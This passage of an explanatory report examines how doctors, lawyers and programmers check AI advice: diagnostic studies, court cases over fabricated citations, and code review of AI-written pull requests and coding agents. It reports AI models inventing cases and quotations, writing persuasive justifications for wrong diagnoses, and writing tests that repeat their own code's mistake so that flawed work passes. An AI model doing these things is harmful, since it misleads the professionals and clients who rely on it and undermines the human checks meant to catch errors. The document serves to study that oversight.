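The task left out almost everything a doctor normally uses, since participants had no patient history, test results or colleagues to ask, and no experience of the invented disease. Doctors also have good reason not to withhold an apparently useful drug just to see what happens, which is why medicine relies on controlled trials to test whether drugs work. But Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training offered no evident protection against the mistake.

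### Physicians who were not misled

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report the main evidence on the other side. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. It included 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. Each physician gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease, once with an AI's prediction and once without. The AI was right in about nine or ten of the 12 cases. Its mistakes were real model errors, although Xu and colleagues chose the images so that every participant would see a similar number of them.

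Some physicians saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations and had to justify whatever diagnosis the AI had made. When that diagnosis was wrong, physicians who were given an explanation read a fluent argument for it.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and with it their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, with or without a written explanation. The 623 lay people in the study had the easier task of telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with a written one.

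Xu explained the difference to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article. In his view, a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an initial opinion.

However, these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would score the same as if she had ignored the AI. The steady scores therefore don't establish that the physicians resisted the advice.

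The study's comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because the students did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia University, presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects against wrong advice. It may well do so, but participants who could not diagnose the cases that the AI got wrong also counted as deferential, whether or not they adopted its answer, and each participant saw only two or three such cases.

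Physicians also seemed to resist the AI less when they saw its prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher with this order, but the order made no detectable difference to physicians' final accuracy.

### Advice during a consultation

Doctors rarely diagnose from a photograph or a page of text alone. They can usually check advice by questioning the patient, which most of these experiments did not allow.

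*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot before seeing the specialist. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the third group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

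Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists had copied the chatbot. Copying should have made their notes on patients who used it differ from their notes on other patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences when they compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

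The trial can't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong, because nobody planted errors or established the correct diagnoses. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes were blank. Excluding blank notes, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. Both may have been right, or the specialist may have followed the chatbot in cases where it wrote what specialists usually write. A classifier would have difficulty detecting a handful of wrong diagnoses copied into hundreds of brief notes. The same specialists also saw patients from all three groups, so any habit they picked up from the reports could have carried over to their other notes.

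Other results suggest that the specialists did use the reports. They spent about 15 seconds reading each one, and their consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone were 29% shorter than those with patients who had not used it. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Specialists can rely on a report this way and still reach their own conclusions, and the trial is good evidence that they did not copy the reports wholesale.

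*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used simulated patients with known diagnoses, so the researchers could identify the AI's mistakes. Thirteen family physicians from the Madrid health service held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with a language model playing the patients. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the physician never saw. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an author affiliation.

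Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it (both figures are adjusted). The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of these (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Physicians also made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) where its wrong suggestion was hidden from them, so only the difference of about 17 percentage points can be overreliance on the advice. With so few consultations, that difference was not statistically significant (P = .09).

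Correct suggestions had a similar effect. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 82% of cases when they could see it and 64% when they could not, a difference of about 18 points. These figures are too imprecise to be conclusive, but they suggest that seeing a diagnosis made physicians more likely to give it, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If so, the assistant improved their accuracy because it was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

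### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they compared wrong advice with different things. Dratsch and Qazi compared it with correct advice, which widens the gap by including the benefit of correct advice. Xu and Cusacovich compared it with no advice, and found little or no certain harm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the British screening readers and the inexperienced aneurysm readers did much worse with wrong AI output than with none.

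Skill at the particular task seems to matter more than seniority. The radiologists who best resisted wrong advice had spent years reading images like the ones in the test. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues had more than ten years of experience on average, but it couldn't help them with an invented disease. Xu's primary care physicians don't fit this pattern easily, since they were poor at the task and yet wrong advice did not lower their scores. This is more likely because their accuracy was already low than because of their expertise.

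Difficult cases should make doctors more willing to take advice and less able to judge it. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. These estimates are shaky because the study rated each case's difficulty by how well unaided physicians had done on it, with only about three unaided consultations per case. If those few physicians did badly by chance, the case would look hard, and physicians with the assistant would appear to do better even if it had no effect. The loss on easy cases is still plausible, since a doctor who would have been right without advice can only become less accurate by changing her answer.

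Doctors who see the AI's advice first do not always copy it. The Chinese specialists read the chatbot's report before seeing each patient who had used it, and their notes on these patients looked like their notes on patients who had not. But they then met the patient and could ask about anything that seemed wrong.

Being able to gather evidence helps only if the evidence is independent of the advice. The physicians in Vinas's study saw a patient's outcome after every decision, but they had let the AI's label determine whom they treated, so the outcomes seemed to confirm the label. Something similar could happen in a consultation with the Madrid assistant, which suggested questions and examinations along with its diagnoses. A physician who asks mainly those questions may learn little that would count against the suggested diagnosis.

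## Why do lawyers file citations they have not checked?

In most of the medical experiments, no real patient depended on the answer. Court records show how professionals behave when a client depends on their work and they have signed it. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Fabricated citations, which are references to cases, papers or quotations that a model has invented, are good evidence about checking. Anyone who looks up an invented case will fail to find it, so a lawyer who files one either has not looked or knows that it is false.

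### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a public database of these decisions since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November. Most concern people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Lawyers therefore account for a little over a third of the total.

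These numbers don't measure how often lawyers skip their checks. Charlotin generally lists a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An error is counted only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Opposing lawyers catch many of the errors, but some cases have no opposing lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen* (2025), a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against a self-represented opponent, and the judge remarked that no adversary was capable of alerting the court.

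Opposing lawyers may also miss errors or not bother to list them. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited it for something it did not support or relied on law from the wrong jurisdiction, but the other side's brief flagged only one quotation. The database can also overcount AI errors. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* (2025), a judge in Missouri called it "simply not credible" that typing errors or poor eyesight had produced an insurer's bad citations, but the court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source rather than AI.

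Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, either, though there were probably a great many. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If lawyers worldwide had filed a million AI-assisted documents, the 800 known cases would be fewer than one in a thousand. If courts also noticed only one bad filing in twenty, the true rate would be about one in sixty. Both assumptions are invented, and no one has good figures to replace them.

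The recent decline in the database's count is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is plausible. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But courts can take months to rule on a filing, so some of this year's decisions concern the work of older models. Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, so if newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

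Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines which lawyers get caught, using the size of their firms. It covers 114 American cases involving lawyers from the database, with court orders dated between June 2023 and October 2025. Some cases involved several firms, so there were 129 firms in total. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in 34 of the cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

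Lawyers in small firms may well check less. Pfefferkorn points to their heavy caseloads and lack of support. But she also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these firms would supply most of the false-citation cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from each kind of firm. Large firms may also employ people who catch false citations before they reach the court, in which case their lawyers could check just as little but get caught less often.

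### What lawyers told the courts

The database records what happened in each case but little about why. In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected court records in which lawyers explained or apologised for their errors. The reporters picked cases that contained an explanation, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often each problem occurs.

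Some lawyers said they hadn't known that AI could invent sources. A California appeals court fined one of them $10,000 after finding that nearly all the legal quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he hadn't checked the quotations against more reliable sources because he was unaware of the problem. That explains why he wasn't suspicious of the AI, but only partly explains why he didn't check. Lawyers need to read a case to learn what the court decided and why, even when they don't doubt that it exists. If he had opened these cases for that purpose, he would have seen that the quotations were wrong.

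Deadlines account for other failures. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief asked his paralegal to draft it, and said he had no time to review the draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verify AI-assisted text, but lost their internet connection while preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline. They missed incorrect text that AI had inserted in their descriptions of five cases. A thorough check can also use up the time the AI saved, a problem legal scholars call the verification-value paradox.

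Other lawyers trusted a familiar product. Westlaw and LexisNexis are the standard American databases for legal research, and both companies now also sell AI tools. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision without understanding that it included AI-assisted research. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had switched to Lexis's AI product after twenty years with Westlaw. The lawyer had never had a problem with the product, disregarded its warning and did not double-check the citations. A lawyer who finds a case in a conventional database can safely assume that it exists, because the database can only return documents it holds. That assumption is unsafe with a tool that writes new text, even one from the same company.

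The Washington lawyer then ran the brief through ProWritingAid and Grammarly, which correct and rewrite prose, and said that quotations had appeared in it unnoticed. A lawyer who verifies a draft and then lets a program edit it has not verified the version she files. Careful research at the start doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Czartorski* (2025), a lawyer found relevant cases himself, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. Charlotin's entry for the case lists three fabricated authorities and two misrepresented ones.

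A lawyer may also use AI output without meaning to. That seems to have happened to a senior crown prosecutor in England, who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

Most often, though, the lawyers in 404 Media's collection blamed someone who worked for them. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a contract paralegal to help draft a brief, then read, finalised and filed it without looking at the cases it cited. In New York, a lawyer whose husband had recently died reviewed a clerk's draft but not its citations. A Texas lawyer read his law clerk's draft without thoroughly examining the cases, and a lawyer in Hawaii did not confirm every citation in a brief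 by a freelance attorney whom the lawyer knew and trusted. Lawyers at bigger firms have given similar accounts. According to Law360's *Hagens Berman Seeks To Limit Sanctions For AI Mistakes*, Hagens Berman told a court that its lawyer had not known about a contract attorney's use of AI and had "only failed to conduct a complete cite check".

Several of these lawyers apparently didn't know that AI was involved, so it would be wrong to say that they trusted AI too much. They trusted a person and skipped a check that would have caught that person's mistakes as well as the AI's. Since these lawyers hadn't checked the junior's draft either, their records, like the experiments with programmers, give little support to the idea that experts accept from a chatbot what they would reject from a junior.

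An Arizona lawyer told the court that the person who wrote the brief was experienced and credentialed, and that he and a supervising attorney had relied on her "professionalism and prior performance". Relying on an assistant's past work is often sensible, but only while the assistant keeps working in the same way. Once assistants start drafting with a tool that can invent cases, their earlier briefs are a much weaker guide to the next one, and their supervisor may not know that anything has changed. The Texas lawyer responded by banning AI and requiring his staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. The printouts would expose a false citation whether a person or a tool had produced it.

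All of these explanations come from people who were trying to avoid punishment, and courts treat contrite lawyers more gently. The federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer after considering the circumstances "as described by counsel" and the lawyer's appreciation of how serious the matter was. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a Florida appeals court that fined an unapologetic lawyer and referred him to the bar over filings that contained at least 46 hallucinations. A lawyer facing sanctions has more reason to claim ignorance or bad luck than to say that he knew the risk and took it.

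Some lawyers' explanations have been false. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not disclose that its errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's own investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Other explanations cannot be confirmed. The Louisiana lawyer could not produce her research history because the colleague who had generated the citations was suspended from practice.

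Lawyers' admissions that nobody checked are more believable than their reasons for not checking, because the admissions concede a breach of duty. But admitting this can also help them, because once an opponent has shown that a cited case doesn't exist, the only other explanation is usually that the lawyer knew it was fake.

### Three checks on a citation

Ignorance can't explain the unchecked citations in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to Brinsa, the lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal AI training. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, as among Delaware's most prominent. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. The lawyer was testing an AI search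 tool, Perplexity Enterprise, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. He assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

According to a 1 July order by the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the brief on 27 January. The next day the lawyer admitted that he had used AI, attributed the failure to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. When the defendants objected, he replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

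One of those authorities, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, is a real case. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

The lawyer's reply ran together several questions that need separate checks.

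| Question | How to check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation in a database of court decisions | The brief may misquote or misdescribe the case |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Open the decision and find the words | The words may concern a different issue |
| Does the case support the argument? | Read the decision and compare it with the claim in the brief | A later court may have overturned it, or the argument may not fit the client's facts |

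Once the quotation marks are deleted, a lawyer no longer needs to check that the words appear in the decision, but still needs to check that the decision supports the proposition. The correction made the error harder to detect, because a reader could no longer search for the quoted words and find them missing. Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had personally reviewed the decisions in the day between the defendants' objection and his correction. She cited *Mata*, in which Castel found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept defending the fake cases after their opponent had said they did not exist.

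The checks also take very different amounts of work. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers software that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. Running it takes a lawyer almost no time, but Hicks stresses that it does not test whether a case supports the point, which requires reading the case carefully. A firm that runs such software on every brief could catch nearly all invented cases and still file briefs like the corrected one in *Leiske*.

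Even a lawyer who reads every cited case may not notice that an argument doesn't match the facts of the dispute. *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by the litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describes a brief that cited genuine cases but relied on an attorney's declaration that did not exist, and a lawsuit that quoted terms that appeared nowhere in the contract. Swick and Ganer were on the other side in these disputes and inferred that AI had written the documents, so their account isn't neutral. But research that Hicks cites found similar weaknesses in tests of AI-written briefs. Even briefs from the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

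The lawyer's account of who was to blame changed during the case. In his first letter he admitted that he had not verified the citations, but he attributed the oversight to the paralegal. In August, another firm told the court it saw inconsistencies in Richards Layton's case against sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*. By November he had accepted full responsibility, and Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She spared the firm because of its policy and training.

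Lawyers commonly delegate checks, and the supervision rules permit it. But Will held that the signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, either to a paralegal or to an AI program. Several people can handle a brief without any of them reading the cases it cites, particularly if each assumes that somebody else has. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* summarises another Delaware case, in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false AI citations in one brief. One of the three said he had received the brief at the last minute.

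The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the underlying dispute despite their lawyer's false citations. In February, while Will was still considering what to do about the citations, she upheld the earlier ruling in the plaintiffs' favour. If the defendants had not complained, the lawyer might have concluded that his way of preparing the brief worked. Unlike a programmer whose code crashes, a lawyer can file false statements of law and see no sign of the error in the result.

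### When AI revises a finished draft

Part of the trouble in *Leiske* and the Washington case came from using AI on text a person had already worked on. A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota suggests that this can harm good work even without invented citations. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz recruited about 100 upper-level law students for the trial. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* summarises their results.

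The students synthesised a set of legal sources, applied the law to a client's problem and revised a written memo. One group used AI at key stages, and the other did most of the work without it. Students with AI scored 50% to 70% higher on the synthesis and finished it sooner. Everyone then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers suggest that AI had given them a stronger foundation for the later work. This counts against the fear that any use of AI leaves a lawyer less able to judge the material alone. But the students may not have become better at legal reasoning in general, since understanding one set of sources well should help with the next task on the same sources.

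In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weaker drafts often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. The researchers interpreted these declines as cases where AI had replaced careful thinking. A bad suggestion could do more harm to a good draft, and students with good drafts needed to recognise which changes to refuse.

Chance may explain part of this pattern, as it may have with the easy and hard cases in the Madrid consultations. Very high and very low scores are usually partly due to luck, so even without AI, the best memos would tend to score lower the second time and the weakest higher. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to the AI.

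Students are reasonable stand-ins for junior lawyers in some respects, because they have learned to read cases and write memos, and the trial gave them tasks that associates also do. Random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the gains in the synthesis task, which court records could not establish. But the trial measured the quality of the students' work, not whether they opened the sources to verify the AI's output. The tasks were also more structured than much legal work. A practising lawyer may have ten other matters open, a client who objects to paying for a second reading, and a paralegal who has supposedly checked the citations already. She may also know the field well enough to spot a bad revision that a student would accept. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

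## How do programmers check AI-written code, and when do they stop?

Programmers, unlike lawyers, can run AI output and see what happens. If a program crashes, the programmer knows at once that something is wrong. But much faulty code runs without any visible error, so programmers also use slower checks that take human attention. That attention has become scarcer as AI writes more of the code.

### Four checks and what they miss

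Programmers who read code follow its logic to check whether it does what it should. Reading can catch mistakes that matter only in rare circumstances. But readers get tired, and they may not know that a distant part of the system depends on the line they are reading.

Running the code is quicker, but it shows only what happens with one set of inputs, and the programmer still has to recognise a wrong result. For example, a script that averages the ages in a survey will produce a believable number even if it treats 99, which the survey uses to mean "no answer", as an age.

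Testing, in the strict sense, means writing small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Programmers can rerun these tests after every change. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and somebody has to know the correct results. This is a particular problem when an AI writes both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over $50, and the AI writes both the code and a test as if orders of exactly $50 also qualified. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the test with the shop's rule.

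The fourth check is a colleague's review of the pull request. The colleague may know things about the system that the author doesn't, but she mostly sees the lines that changed. She may also assume that the author has already read, run and tested the code, and if the author is counting on her to do that, nobody has checked it.

### What programmers say they do

Researchers who write code for their own studies most often check AI-written code by simply running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey of such researchers in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 40% were student research assistants. The median respondent had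 been programming for six years. O'Brien and her co-authors could classify 506 of the accounts, many of which mentioned more than one check.

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
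| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

These figures understate how much checking people did, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks that respondents mentioned. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot, for instance, must have run the code but did not count as having run it. The shortage of tests may not be due to AI, since only 28.7% of these researchers regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code, in their programming overall. Many of the tasks were also small, such as changing the colours in a bar chart, and hardly needed a test suite.

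Running the code is a weaker check in science than in most programming, since researchers often write code to find an answer they don't yet know. Yet the checks respondents reported were not reliably related to how confident they were in their evaluation. They tended to be more confident in it if they had confidence in the tool or thought they could have managed without it. More and less experienced programmers reported similar checks, but the less experienced had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while the more experienced had more confidence in themselves.

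Professional code reviewers describe a more demanding routine. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 58% had developed software for more than seven years and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. To verify complicated logic in AI-written code, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests, compared with 52.1% for human-written code, and 20.5% said they rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11.1%. Fewer said they ask for clarification (50.0% against 70.9%) or step through the code in their heads (46.2% against 56.4%). On average, they reported using about the same number of methods for both kinds of code.

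Some of these reviewers were aware of the problem with AI-written tests. Of the 158 who explained why AI's pull requests were harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests. Another 64 said that AI-written code can overlook the project's wider context and constraints, a problem reviewers can't find by looking only at the changed lines, and 42 complained about the size or number of the changes. These are reports of what people generally do, and eye tracking has shown that reviewers can make their reading sound better than it was.

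### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged (added to the shared code) per engineer. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

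At one company, the average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. About 90% of the April pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
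| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in output, the number of pull requests that received a human review with comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

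The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read the extra code as closely as before, and it was no better, their comments should have increased too, even though a careful reading can find nothing wrong. Automated reviewers may explain part of this, since they could have pointed out faults before a human looked. The simpler explanation is that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading and the extra work exceeded it.

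Reviewers did not seem to go easier on AI-written code than on other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This fits the experiments with authorship labels, which found no sign that people read AI's code less closely than a person's. Human review declined at this company as the volume of code grew, partly because management began, late in the study, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

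Any harm from this thinner review is hard to find in the company's records. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The study presents this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to change later. The study also had no comparison company, so some of the changes in review might have happened without the target.

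Automated review has also spread to the open-source projects that Duma and colleagues studied, where AI agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the reviewed pull requests written by AI and 53% of those written by people.

### Why a fast merge need not be a careless one

Open-source projects often merge AI's pull requests quickly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers neglect them. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 9,428 pull requests by five AI agents from 489 popular Python projects. They compared 2,275 of the merged ones with the same number of merged pull requests by people. On average, all five agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but those of four agents drew more comments. Some of these differences were not statistically significant, and the table omits them.

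| Agent | Time to merge | Comments | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Shorter | More | Fewer files and lines |
| OpenAI Codex | Shorter | Fewer | Very slightly fewer lines |
| Cursor | No clear difference | More | Very slightly fewer files |
| Devin | Very slightly shorter | More | More lines |
| Claude Code | No clear difference | No clear difference | More files and lines |

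Copilot's pull requests were smaller than people's and merged faster, despite more discussion. Claude Code's were larger and merged no faster. Both results are consistent with reviewers spending less time on small changes because there is less to check. Even a conscientious reviewer needs only a minute to approve a spelling correction in the documentation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that agents often get narrow, well-defined tasks. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) also cites Ogenrwot and Businge's finding that agents' pull requests were smaller and more localised than people's.

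Size explains Codex's results less well. Its changes were nearly as large as people's, but they merged faster and with fewer comments. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests received no comments. Some of these changes may have been easy in ways that a line count doesn't measure. In other cases, the person who asked Codex for the change may have read it before opening the pull request. According to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), 88.7% of agents' pull requests involved only one person. GitHub may have no record of whether that person had already checked the code, and there was no second reader to catch anything she missed.

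The number of comments on a pull request is an unreliable measure of how closely people checked it, because many comments come from bots. *A Task-Level Evaluation* found that Copilot's pull requests drew an average of 1.31 comments from people and 1.25 from bots.

The comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also leaves out the pull requests that projects rejected. The projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's, and the merged ones were probably easier to accept. But a rejection doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicated work, and failed builds or tests.

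### What happens after the merge

If reviewers let more faults through in AI-written code, developers should have to repair it more often later. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, looked for this pattern in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They tracked each added line until a later change altered or removed it, and classified the purpose of that change. Developers reworked AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but they made corrective changes, which include bug and security fixes, to AI-written lines at a 46% higher rate. AI contributions also introduced more security weaknesses than human ones.

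The maintenance burden of a project's AI-written code was on average about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of changes the project merged without review. Review may have prevented some of this work, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways. Xia and Miller found that weak testing and poorly maintained code were also associated with a higher burden, although neither relationship was statistically significant.

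Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reported results more favourable to AI, finding that agents' merged pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. Their study ended earlier, in November 2025, and used a matched sample from Python projects, while Xia and Miller followed every line in a more varied set. Both studies could count only the faults that somebody noticed. Developers who distrust AI-written code may inspect it more closely after the merge and find more faults, while code that nobody inspects would appear to have very few.

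### From approving each step to supervising an agent

Reviewers see a pull request when the work is finished, but a programmer using a coding agent can also check the agent's work along the way. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each edit or command. Users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent at any time.

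Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data less favourably, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

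Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if users paid no closer attention. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse permission for it, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which these data don't include.

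Experienced users might reasonably delegate more because they give better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from a user rated as expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, passing tests, saved code and the user's own confirmation counted as verification, so a session that produced the free-delivery mistake could have met that standard. An AI model also rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify, so the ratings may favour people whose sessions were going well.

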